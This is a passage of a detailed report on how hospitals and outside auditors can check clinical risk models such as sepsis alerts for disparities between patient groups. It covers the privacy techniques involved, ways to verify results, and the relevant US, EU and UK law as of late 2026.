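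Zeros can also be a problem. HBS releases a zero only if no other value was possible, such as the number of COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018. If a model missed nobody in a group, or flagged nobody, the checkers would have to withhold that count. OpenSAFELY usually allows zeros but warns that a result of 0% or 100% can reveal something about everyone in a group. Such results can be the most important in an audit. For example, the Stanford end-of-life model missed all 13 men in one Hispanic subgroup.

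OpenSAFELY's guide also suggests that researchers who repeatedly redact an "age 95+" row consider merging it with ages 90 to 94. This is reasonable statistical advice, but the comparison of early warning scores described earlier found that which score performs best changes at about this age.

Suppressing small counts in death statistics hides more data about some racial and ethnic groups than others. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* counted deaths by race, type of infection and year using CDC WONDER, a federal online database that withholds counts below 10. The database withheld 37% of the counts for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, 27% for Hispanic people and 21% for Black people. The published totals imply that it withheld none for White people. Emezue and Udmuangpia (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years of Firearm Homicides and Suicides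 Among US Children*, pooled seven years of national data and still found too few deaths for a reliable rate in 10 of the 12 categories for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. An audit at one hospital will have far fewer cases than these national datasets.

A checker can sometimes release a range instead of withholding the result. OpenSAFELY's guide describes a rounding method in which 3 stands for any count from 1 to 6, 9 for 7 to 12, and so on in steps of six. If a model missed 6 of 20 patients, the released numbers would be 3 and 21, which stand for 1 to 6 and 19 to 24. A reader could work out that the miss rate is between 4% and 32%. This range is wide, but it rules out a miss rate of 60%.

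The guide also says that regression coefficients generally carry little disclosure risk. An auditor could therefore ask to release a difference in miss rates adjusted for age and diagnosis, with its confidence interval, when the counts behind it are too small to publish. The checkers would still have to review the regression, because a regression with group as its only input could reveal the counts.

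### Letting the hospital run the audit

The hospital can also do the whole calculation itself, so that no individual record leaves the hospital. It agrees on a plan with the auditor, compares its stored predictions with the outcomes, and releases a table for each group that counts missed patients, correct alerts, false alarms and correct non-alerts.

Such tables can serve as legal evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to compare a childcare-benefit fraud model's decisions across gender groups. The institute could not see the model's inputs or query it, but according to Zaccour and colleagues, the comparison still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

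A hospital that chooses the groups can publish an accurate but misleading audit. For example, releasing only the totals by race and by sex would hide the high miss rate among Black women in the earlier table. The auditor should therefore choose the groups, the threshold, the outcome definition and the dates before anyone sees the results. The hospital may need to refuse a group for privacy reasons, but it should say which one. Zaccour and colleagues want data holders to consult independent researchers about which groups to compare, and to release such tables by default instead of waiting for freedom-of-information requests. They also warn that an organization can use poor data to appear transparent while hiding disparities.

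Outsiders must also be able to trust the numbers. They can check that the group counts add up to the overall totals, and that those totals match the number of cases the hospital has reported elsewhere. But these checks would not detect whether the hospital had moved patients from one cell to another. If it recorded 20 of B's 60 missed patients as flagged, B's miss rate would fall from 30% to 20%, but B would still have 200 patients with the outcome.

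An inspector with brief access to the records could detect this. Checking a random 20 of B's 160 supposedly flagged patients against the original alert log would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one without an alert. Before the auditor names the groups, the hospital could also publish a cryptographic hash of its data file, which is a short code calculated from the file that in practice changes if the file is altered at all. The inspector could then confirm that the hospital had not altered the file after learning which groups mattered, though the hash would not show that the file was originally accurate.

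Adding noise to the tables usually reduces accuracy only slightly, as the earlier experiments showed, but it makes checking harder because the counts no longer add up exactly. At ε = 0.1, the noise typically changes a count by about 14 patients. A hospital could subtract 14 from B's 60 misses, lowering the miss rate from 30% to about 25%, and the change would look like ordinary noise. An inspector should therefore see the counts before the hospital adds the noise.

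### A third party that holds the labels

An outside body can hold the group labels. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed such trusted third parties in 2017 so that organizations could check their models for discrimination without holding sensitive data themselves.

In a hospital audit, the third party would hold each patient's group label under a code number. The hospital would send the predictions and outcomes under the same codes, without names or the rest of the medical record. The third party would join the two files, calculate the tables and delete the joined file. A census office could do this well. Ouyang and colleagues found that its race data can be more complete than the race data in medical records.

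This arrangement prevents the hospital from altering the labels, but the hospital still supplies the predictions and outcomes, so the spot checks are still needed. The third party also holds the joined file for a time, and a breach would expose it.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two technology companies that use outside help with such audits. Airbnb measures racial gaps in how often bookings are accepted. A third party estimates race, and an outside facilitator helps with the calculation. Meta relies on outside facilitators to measure the fairness of its ad delivery.

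### LinkedIn's encrypted audit

LinkedIn, where Osoba and colleagues work, uses encryption so that no team sees a member's race estimate next to that member's results. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race. For the rest, the company uses BISG to estimate the probability of each race from surname and ZIP code area.

Two teams take part. The testing team holds the race data, and the product team holds the model's scores and the outcomes. The audit proceeds as follows:

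1. The testing team randomly changes 5.26% of the self-reported labels (ε = 4.5) and combines them with the BISG estimates. It also lowers probabilities above 0.825 by a small random amount, so that self-reports do not stand out from estimates.
2. It encrypts the member numbers and the race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
3. The product team encrypts those member numbers a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own member numbers and results, both encrypted.
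4. The testing team adds its own encryption to the product team's member numbers. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so a member now has the same code in both files. The team matches the files and deletes the codes.
5. It decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have member numbers attached, and uses them to calculate weighted totals of the encrypted results.
6. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates each group's average.

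The fifth step uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose three patients had the outcome, their probabilities of being in B are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model missed the first and third. The weighted number of misses is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the weighted number of patients is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4, so the estimated miss rate is 64%. Before sending these two totals, the testing team multiplies both by the same secret number, such as 7. The product team decrypts 6.3 and 9.8 and gets the same 64% without learning the original totals.

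The randomization alone gives weak protection. At ε = 4.5, a member's released label can be up to 90 times as likely under one true race as under another. Osoba and colleagues rely mostly on encryption and data deletion to protect members, and use the randomization mainly to stop anyone from identifying self-reports by comparing repeated audits.

The researchers tested the encrypted arithmetic on invented data for 40,000 searches with known correct answers. Every result was within 0.0003 of the correct answer. This is strong evidence that encryption does not distort the calculation, but the test provides no evidence about errors in the race estimates, because the researchers made race independent of the results in the invented data. Encryption would reproduce the bias that weighting caused in the two-neighborhood example.

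LinkedIn used the system on two real ranking models and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. It counts a difference as a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not all overlap, which is too lenient. Suppose two groups have miss rates of 20% and 29%, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is 9 points with a margin of about 7, so it is statistically significant.

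In one of the two audits, every group's ranking quality was less than 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the audit excluded people outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be sound, but it does not cover all the model's users.

### What a hospital would have to change

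Most US hospitals record race, so a hospital could use actual labels instead of BISG probabilities and avoid the bias from weighting. But a hospital that holds both the labels and the predictions gains little from comparing them under encryption. The method makes more sense when a census office or an insurer holds better labels and is not allowed to share them.

The hospital would also need a different formula. LinkedIn's "false positive rate" divides false alarms by everyone in the group, not just by people without the outcome. Doing the same with misses would badly understate a disparity. If one patient in ten has the outcome, B's 60 misses among 2,000 patients and A's 80 among 8,000 would give rates of 3% and 1% instead of 30% and 10%. To get the correct rates, the hospital would encrypt one column marking missed patients and another marking everyone with the outcome, and the holder of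 the labels would total both.

Matching could also fail more often than at LinkedIn, where the two teams share a member number. A hospital and a census office may have only names and birth dates in common. One misspelling produces a completely different code, so the patient drops out of the audit. If names from one ethnic group have more spelling variants, the audit will lose more patients from that group.

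Encryption protects patient data during the calculation, but the published result can still reveal information about individuals. If only three patients in a group had the outcome and the published miss rate is 100%, readers can tell that the model missed all three. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes for this reason, but doing so here could leave small groups out of the results, as output checks do. A hospital could instead add noise to the final totals, as Meta does.

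Cost may be the biggest obstacle. Osoba and colleagues found that testing software shared by two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software for one. LinkedIn's design protects members' privacy, but the audit isn't independent because both teams work for LinkedIn. A hospital would get both privacy and independence only if an outside body ran one side of the audit.

### Adding up results from several hospitals

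In a federated evaluation, several hospitals run the same audit code on their own records and send only the results to a coordinator. OpenSAFELY works in a similar way, and the OECD describes OpenSAFELY's data storage as federated. The hospitals must use the same threshold, outcome definition and race categories so that the coordinator can add up their counts of missed and flagged patients. The coordinator can also check calibration if each hospital sends the number of patients, the sum of their predicted risks and the number of outcomes for each band of risk. An AUC can't be calculated this way, because it requires comparing the scores of patients at different hospitals.

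Suppose the 19 flagged patients under 34 in the Boston sepsis results were split across the three hospitals as 5, 6 and 8. With a minimum count of 11, no hospital could release its own count, but together they could release the total of 19. To calculate the total without revealing their counts, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. The hospitals might then send 45, −59 and 33. No single number reveals a hospital's count, but the random parts cancel when the three are added, leaving 19. The same method gives the total of 35 missed patients, so the miss rate is 35 of 54, or 65%.

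The disadvantage is that the auditor no longer knows which hospital has the problem. A difference between hospitals can then look like a difference between groups, as in the earlier pooling example. To reveal the difference between them, the hospitals could publish their overall miss rates, which cover enough patients to release. If two of the three hospitals share their counts with each other, they can work out the third's, so this method is safer with more participants.

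### Israel's public file of births

To let anyone check its results, a data holder can publish an altered version of the whole dataset. In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health released 165,915 synthetic records representing the single births of 2014. Hod and Canetti, who helped design the release, believe it was the first of its kind in the world (*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, 2025). A program generated the records with differential privacy at ε = 9.98. In theory this is weak protection, because one person's data could make a given result up to about 21,600 times as likely. Hod and Canetti say that the value is typical of past releases and that published evidence suggests it protects against realistic attackers.

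The file has six fields: month of birth, mother's age, how many live births she has had so far, week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. Mother's age is grouped into ten bands, which are five years wide from 20 to 34 and two or three years wide from 35 to 44, with open bands below 18 and above 44. A hospital preparing data for an audit could also use narrow bands at the ages where it expects the model's performance to change and wide bands elsewhere.

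The approval process shaped the file as much as the mathematics did. Hod and Canetti first proposed publishing noisy tables, but the ministry's research platform insisted on individual records. It then objected that some people might regard synthetic data as fake, and agreed only after Hod and Canetti added a test that each synthetic record resembles a real one. Officials responsible for the registry later required every combination of values in the file to appear at least twice, even though the records were synthetic. The research platform, the registry's steward, the chief data officer and the legal department all reviewed the release.

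The ministry also set accuracy tests that the file had to pass, including tests of tables, averages and regressions, and published the results. These tests are the most useful part for auditors. Synthetic data often erase disparities, as the earlier experiments showed, so a hospital that publishes such a file should also test how accurately the file reproduces each group's miss rate. The Israeli file, which leaves out twins, could not support most audits of a clinical model because it contains no ethnicity, location or predictions.

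### How the options compare

| Arrangement | Detail available to the auditor | Who sees individual records | Independence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure workspace, as in All of Us | High | Approved researchers | High | Running the system and checking outputs |
| Code sent to the data, as in OpenSAFELY | High, but with fewer methods | The data's existing holders | High | The same, plus writing code without seeing the data |
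| Hospital-run tables | Only the agreed groups | The hospital | Low without an inspector | Low |
| Third party with the labels | Only the agreed groups | The third party, for a time | Fairly high | Setting up a body that everyone trusts |
| Encrypted calculation | Only the agreed groups | Nobody sees labels and results by name | Depends on who runs each side | Very high |
| Federated evaluation | Agreed groups, at each hospital or combined | Each hospital | Fairly low without inspectors | Standardizing data at every hospital |
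| Public synthetic file | Few fields | Only the original holder | High for the analysis, low for the data | Designing and approving the release |

Tables with an inspector's spot check are the best place to start for a hospital that wants to know whether its sepsis alert misses more patients in one group, because they need no new technology and use the original predictions. If the tables show a disparity, a secure research environment is much better for finding out whether it comes from one ward, one diagnosis or one input. Encryption is worth using mainly when the law or a lack of trust prevents anyone from joining the two files.

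### What a data agreement should specify

The hospital and the auditor need a written agreement in every arrangement except a public release. OpenSAFELY publishes the one its users sign, which is a good model for conduct. It limits them to an approved project, requires training, forbids attempts to identify patients and allows the platform to log their activity. Users must report security incidents immediately, and a breach can cost them or their whole organization access. An audit also needs terms that protect the quality and independence of its results:

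| Subject | What the agreement should say |
|---|---|
| Patients | Which patients and dates it covers, including every group needed for comparison |
| Predictions | That the hospital will supply the original ones, with the model version and threshold |
| Labels | Who recorded them, how many are missing, and how the hospital merged or altered them |
| Links between records | That each patient has a random code, so that the auditor can recognize repeat visits |
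| Groups | That the auditor chooses them, and how to request another comparison later |
| Small counts | The minimum, what replaces a withheld number, and who decides on exceptions |
| Output checks | How long they take and the permitted reasons for refusal |
| Publication | That the hospital can remove identifying details but can't block an unfavorable result |
| Verification | How long the hospital keeps the data and code, and who may inspect them |

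Some data holders get the first item wrong. According to *Dying in Darkness*, some US public health authorities leave out everyone who is not Native American when they share data with tribal health organizations. Those organizations can then calculate rates for their own communities but have nothing to compare them with, so they can't measure disparities.

The time spent checking outputs also needs a limit. HBS allows five working days for each set, which is manageable for one table but slow for an auditor who needs ten rounds of follow-up questions.

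The agreement should also last long enough to repeat the audit. OpenSAFELY's user agreements expire after three years, and LMC, a body that represents family doctors, gives March 31, 2027, as the end date for the current service. In the US primary care records described earlier, nearly all the late race labels had arrived within three years. An auditor whose access ended sooner could miss the patients whose race was recorded last.

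## What the law requires, permits and forbids

A hospital in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom can usually find a lawful way to compare its model's miss rates by age, place and ethnicity. The laws differ more on who else may see the records, and few of them require anyone to make the comparison. Several of the rules changed in 2026:

| Rule | Subject | Status on December 5, 2026 |
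|---|---|---|
| HIPAA limited data set | Sharing dates and finer geography under an agreement | In force |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule changes | Mainly patients' access to their own records | Final, effective January 19, 2027 |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Discrimination through clinical decision tools | In force |
| HTI-1 "source attributes" | Facts that US software makers must disclose about predictive tools | In force, but repealed from December 28, 2026 |
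| AI Act, Article 4a (replacing Article 10(5)) | Using sensitive data to detect bias | In force since July 27, 2026 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Includes bias checks by developers | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR | Includes the definition of personal data | Proposed |
| European Health Data Space, reuse of records | Access for research and evaluation | Adopted, mostly applies from March 26, 2029 |
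| UK Equality Act and Data Protection Act | Equality duties and equality monitoring | In force |

### HIPAA's limited data set

A limited data set has more detail than a Safe Harbor release but less than a full record. It leaves out names, street addresses, phone numbers, record numbers and other direct identifiers. It can keep full dates and, according to Saint Louis University's *Limited Data Sets and Data Use Agreements*, the town, city, state and ZIP code. It can also keep race and exact ages above 89, because neither is on the list of identifiers to remove. The list doesn't exclude every unique code, so the hospital can give each patient a random number that lets the auditor recognize repeat visits.

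County data is also allowed. HHS gives the example of a researcher who needs counties when the hospital has only postal addresses. The hospital may hire a contractor to convert the addresses to counties.

The hospital may share a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations. A journalist who wants to hold a hospital to account does not qualify unless the project counts as research, which HIPAA defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

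The recipient must sign a data use agreement that states what it may do with the data and who may see them. It must not identify or contact the patients, and it must hold its subcontractors to the same terms. According to NIH (2019), a hospital that learns of a pattern of violations must try to stop them and, if that fails, must stop sharing data and notify HHS. A recipient that HIPAA already covers, such as another hospital, also violates the Privacy Rule if it breaches the agreement. For other recipients, such as an independent research institute, the main sanctions are those in the agreement, so the hospital should write real penalties into it.

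### When a hospital audits itself

HIPAA lets a hospital use its full records for "health care operations" without asking patients, and the term includes assessing and improving the quality of care. Checking whether a sepsis alert misses more patients in one group fits this description well. The hospital may use exact ages, home addresses and recorded race, and may estimate race from names where the record has none. It may use only the information the audit needs.

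The same provision allows an outside auditor to work as the hospital's "business associate", a contractor bound by HIPAA's rules on privacy and security. The auditor can then see all the data the audit requires. This is the simplest lawful route to full data in the United States, but the hospital has to want the audit, and it controls the contract.

A hospital cannot use the operations route for a study whose main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge. Such a study is research, and the hospital needs patients' permission, a waiver from a review board, or a limited or de-identified data set. A hospital that audits its alert to improve care, and later decides that other hospitals would benefit from the results, has not broken the rule. It should record its original purpose in case anyone asks.

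HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, which take effect on January 19, 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Hospitals then have 180 days to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The changes cut the time for giving patients their own records from 30 days to 15 and support transfers to health apps. A patients' group could use these changes to collect its members' records for an audit, but volunteers are unlikely to be typical patients, and few of them will have had sepsis.

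### The US duty not to discriminate through decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule counts Medicare payments as federal money (DLA Piper, 2024), so the ban applies to any hospital that accepts them. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or not, so it applies to both the Epic Sepsis Model and a LACE score that a nurse adds up on paper.

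The relevant section is 45 CFR 92.210, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. It has three parts:

1. The hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

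Hospitals have had to comply since May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

The second part depends on a model's inputs, but a model can have a racial gap without using race, as the Boston admission model described earlier did. A hospital would have to identify that model because it uses age, regardless of its racial gap. A model that used only vital signs might not have to be identified. The general ban would still apply to it, but a hospital that never compares miss rates by race is unlikely to discover a racial gap.

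The section also does not require hospitals to audit their tools or collect demographic data. When HHS issued the rule, it explained that what is reasonable depends on factors such as the hospital's size, whether it uses the tool as the developer intended, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. An audit by demographic group would be good evidence of reasonable effort, but a small hospital might satisfy the rule with much less.

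Enforcement is another weakness. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Most gaps in miss rates fall into this category. The regulation is still in effect, but a hospital with an unintended gap now has less reason to expect a federal investigation.

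### The end of the federal model card

The identification duty is easier to meet if the developer discloses what goes into a tool. Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required this of companies that sell certified health record software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they must give users 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they offer, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of specific demographic data among these attributes. The rule also calls for measures of fairness. People often call the full set a model card.

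ONC, the HHS office that certifies this software, repealed the model card requirement in October 2026 through the HTI-5 rule. The repeal takes effect on December 28 and also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their tools. ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC dropped or postponed the other 20 removals but kept the repeal of the model card requirement.

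Its reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the subject opposed the repeal. Some pointed out that the card's real readers are the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

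ONC is probably right about clinicians, but that is a poor reason to remove information that other people use. The nondiscrimination rule is an even weaker reason, because it requires hospitals to find out which tools use race, sex or age, and the card was the easiest place to look.

The loss to auditors is real but limited. A developer's figures come from its own test data, so they could not show whether the alert misses more patients of one group at a particular hospital. A hospital can ask for the same facts in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) supplies sample clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. The federal rule gave large hospital systems and small rural hospitals the same information. Large systems can insist on getting it by contract, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining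 power.

### What the US government collects about race and gender

Federal standards influence which group labels a hospital records. In March 2024 the White House budget office (OMB) revised its standard for race and ethnicity data. It combined the race and ethnicity questions into one, added a Middle Eastern or North African category, and asked agencies to collect more detailed groups by default, which would help with the problem of merged groups. In September 2025 OMB extended the agencies' deadline to comply from March 2029 to September 2029. Until hospitals adopt the new question, their records will continue to list most Middle Eastern patients as White.

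An executive order of January 2025, by contrast, told agencies to stop asking about gender identity on federal forms. The HTI-5 proposal would have removed sexual orientation and gender identity from the demographic fields that certified record software must support, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's year-end moves mark a strategic pivot in federal health IT policy*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not list patient demographics among the criteria it changes, so this part of the proposal appears not to have been adopted. Hospitals may still record this information, but auditors can expect it to be missing more often.

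Medicare also withdrew an incentive in August 2025, when it dropped a quality measure for which hospitals reported whether they collected demographic data and compared their results by group. No federal rule prohibits either practice.

### Federal agencies that can't measure their own disparities

Federal agencies face stricter limits than private hospitals. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency keep only the personal information that is relevant and necessary to its work, and restricts sharing between agencies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs OMB's approval before it asks ten or more people the same questions. Both laws apply data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect and share no more data than it needs.

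*The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examined how these limits affect assessments of racial disparity. A 2021 executive order had required agencies to check whether their programs served racial groups equally. The paper studied agencies that handle large numbers of claims and every agency that had filed an "equity action plan" under the order. It found broad agreement that the assessments were worthwhile, and few objections on privacy grounds. But major agencies did not collect data on race, and the Privacy Act could prohibit them from obtaining it by linking their records to another agency's data.

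The study of tax audits described earlier had to rely on proxies for this reason.

King and colleagues provide good evidence that data minimization obstructs audits in government, because they draw on what the agencies reported. Their evidence does not show how many disparities the agencies missed. An agency may also find it convenient to blame the law for an assessment it has no budget or wish to carry out. In January 2025 the president revoked the order that required the assessments, so removing the legal barriers today would not by itself produce many audits. The findings apply directly to federally run hospitals, such as those for veterans. Private hospitals are not subject to the Privacy Act.

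The main objection to loosening these limits is that a government can use data for purposes it did not mention when collecting them. The classic example is the army's use of census counts against Japanese Americans in 1942. More recently, the Associated Press reported in July 2025 that immigration officials would get access to the personal data of Medicaid's 79 million enrollees, including home addresses and ethnicities. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge temporarily blocked the use of their residents' data for immigration enforcement. People who fear such uses may refuse to state their race or avoid care, and either would make an audit less accurate.

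These objections are strong against a general power to link records, but much weaker against a narrow exception for audits. Congress could let a statistical agency that already holds race data act as the kind of trusted third party described earlier, and forbid anyone from using the matched file to make decisions about individuals. A later government could repeal that ban, which is a good reason to delete the file quickly.

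### European limits on sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health, unless a listed exception applies. Age and district are ordinary personal data, but an audit of miss rates also needs each patient's diagnosis. Even an audit by age alone therefore requires an exception.

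Four exceptions matter most here: the patient's explicit consent, the management of health services, scientific research or statistics, and substantial public interest. The last three depend largely on EU or national law, so the same audit may be easier to justify in one country than in another. Consent is available everywhere but works poorly for audits, because patients who agree may differ from those who refuse or are too ill to answer.

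Inferring ethnicity from surnames does not avoid these rules. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if they can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A hospital that estimated each patient's ethnicity from a name would be creating sensitive data and need an exception to do so.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, such as a table of miss rates in which nobody can identify a patient. The person who calculates the table still needs permission to process the records behind it.

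### The AI Act's allowance for detecting bias

Developers complained that they could not lawfully check their systems for ethnic bias, and the AI Act of 2024 addressed this in Article 10(5). It let "providers", the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provision set six conditions, and the provider had to meet all of them:

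| Condition in Article 10(5) | What it would mean for an audit of a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job | The provider has to explain why. Evidence that synthetic data can erase a disparity would help |
| Technical limits on reuse, with up-to-date security and pseudonymization | The audit file has codes instead of names, and staff can't use it to train a new model |
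| Strict and documented control of access | Only named people, bound to confidentiality, can open the file |
| No other party may receive or access the data | The provider can't pass the file to an independent auditor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The provider may have to delete the file before anyone can check the audit |
| A written record of why the data were necessary | The explanation for the first condition goes on file |

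The fourth and fifth conditions protect patients but make independent checks harder. An inspector who visits two years later may find no file. The provider could reduce the problem by keeping the code and the final tables, which contain no sensitive personal data if the counts are large enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to extend this allowance to systems that are not high-risk and to organizations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers. The EU's data protection authorities called for stricter conditions. So did the European Parliament, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the final agreement restored the test of strict necessity.

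The result is Regulation 2026/1744, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and came into force three days later. It moves the allowance to a new Article 4a. DLA Piper describes the article's safeguards as cumulative, like the old ones, and the first is still that no other data would do. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the wider allowance among the changes that affect both providers and deployers. This matters for clinical audits because a hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer, and it holds the outcomes and group labels that the developer lacks.

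Article 4a permits bias checks but does not require them. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do require providers to examine their data for bias. The regulation delayed these rules, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage of patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many clinical risk models fall into the second group. Article 4a is one of the Act's general provisions, so a hospital apparently does not have to wait for either date to use it.

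A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, including by narrowing the definition of personal data for recipients who have no realistic means of identifying anyone. This change could help an auditor who receives coded records without the key. In July 2026 the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so auditors cannot rely on it yet.

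None of this helps if a hospital has never recorded ethnicity. Many European health systems do not, and French law is especially restrictive about collecting ethnic data. An auditor in such a system may have only country of birth or nationality, which misses the children and grandchildren of immigrants.

### Who could use the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will give outsiders a standard way to apply for health records. Most of its rules on reusing data apply from March 26, 2029. Some types of data follow two years later, including genetic data and data on social and economic influences on health. An audit by income or education may therefore have to wait until 2031.

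Any person or organization can apply, including a university, a company or a patients' group, but the purpose must be on the regulation's list. One listed purpose is scientific research that contributes to the quality and safety of care, which expressly includes testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems. A university's fairness audit fits this purpose well. A journalist would have to present an audit as scientific research. Only public bodies can apply for purposes such as public health, policymaking and official statistics.

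The applicant goes to a national health data access body, which normally has three months to decide on a complete application. There are two kinds of access:

- *A data request* produces only an anonymous statistical answer. An auditor could ask for the number of missed and flagged patients in each group, provided the data holder had stored the model's original predictions.
- *A data permit* gives access to individual records inside a secure research environment. The records are anonymous unless the applicant shows that this would defeat the purpose, in which case codes replace the names. The applicant may take out only anonymous results.

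Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. This helps audits because it stops a company from withholding an unfavorable result.

Patients have a right to opt out of this reuse. If people in one ethnic group opt out more often than people in another, the audit may misjudge that group's miss rate, and the auditor will have no records to check it against. The access body could at least publish the number of opt-outs by age and region. Auditors also can't use the regulation to obtain ethnicity data that no hospital recorded.

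### Equality duties in the United Kingdom

UK law comes closest to requiring an audit. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities in Great Britain, including NHS hospitals, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The protected characteristics include age, race, sex and disability. The duty applies to how an authority makes decisions and does not require equal results.

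In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had breached the due regard duty when it tried out facial recognition in public. The force had never checked, itself or through an independent party, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but held that the police still had to meet their own duty. An NHS hospital that installs a sepsis alert relying on the vendor's assurances could face the same criticism. However, no court appears to have applied the ruling to a clinical risk model, and a hospital might meet the duty with a good external study instead of its own audit.

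The UK kept the GDPR's protection of special categories of personal data after leaving the EU. Under its Data Protection Act 2018, an organization may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation if it needs them to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. It may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress. People can tell the organization in writing to stop using their data.

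The condition covers ethnicity data used to compare ethnic groups, but it covers health data only when the purpose is to compare people in different states of health. The hospital therefore needs another condition for using the sepsis diagnoses, such as research or the management of health services. Age needs no such condition because it is not special category data.

Doctors also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. The team that treats patients can audit its own care without asking them. An outside auditor in England or Wales who wants identifiable records generally needs either the patients' consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which can set the duty aside for medical purposes. Many research projects avoid this requirement by working with coded records in a secure research environment.

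In September 2026 the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS*, following a national roundtable in July. The Observatory's announcement, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), emphasizes involving patients from diverse communities early. It came out alongside a national commission's recommendations on regulating AI in health care. Neither document changes the law. For audits, early involvement could mean asking patients which groups to compare and which errors worry them most, before the hospital switches the alert on.

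### One audit in three jurisdictions

Suppose an auditor wants to know a sepsis alert's miss rates for patients aged 90 and over, broken down by ethnicity and district (a county in the United States or a local authority in the United Kingdom).

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own audit | Health care operations | Management of health services, and Article 4a for ethnicity | Management of health services, and the equality-monitoring condition for ethnicity |
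| An outside contractor for the hospital | Business associate agreement | Possible under a GDPR processing contract, but the ban on access by other parties makes ethnicity uncertain | Processing contract, plus a basis in confidentiality law if patients are identifiable |
| An independent researcher | Limited data set with county, exact age and race | National research law now, a Health Data Space permit from 2029 | Coded records in a secure environment, or section 251 approval |
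| The likeliest obstacle | The hospital may refuse, since HIPAA permits sharing but does not require it | Nobody recorded ethnicity | Time needed for approvals |

In the United States, the independent researcher asks the hospital for a limited data set containing the alert log, sepsis diagnoses, county, age and race, with a random code for each patient. Both sides sign a data use agreement, and HIPAA allows the researcher to calculate every rate. Publishing the rates is harder, because a limited data set is still protected information and Safe Harbor does not allow counties. An expert would have to confirm that readers could not identify anyone from the table. The age group can stay, since Safe Harbor allows a single category for 90 and over.

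In an EU country where hospitals record ethnicity, a hospital would write down why it needs the real ethnicity labels, restrict the file to a few employees and calculate the rates itself. It could then give an outside auditor an anonymous table of the rates. Where hospitals do not record ethnicity, the audit can cover only age and district, unless the hospital starts asking patients for their ethnicity or a national register can supply it.

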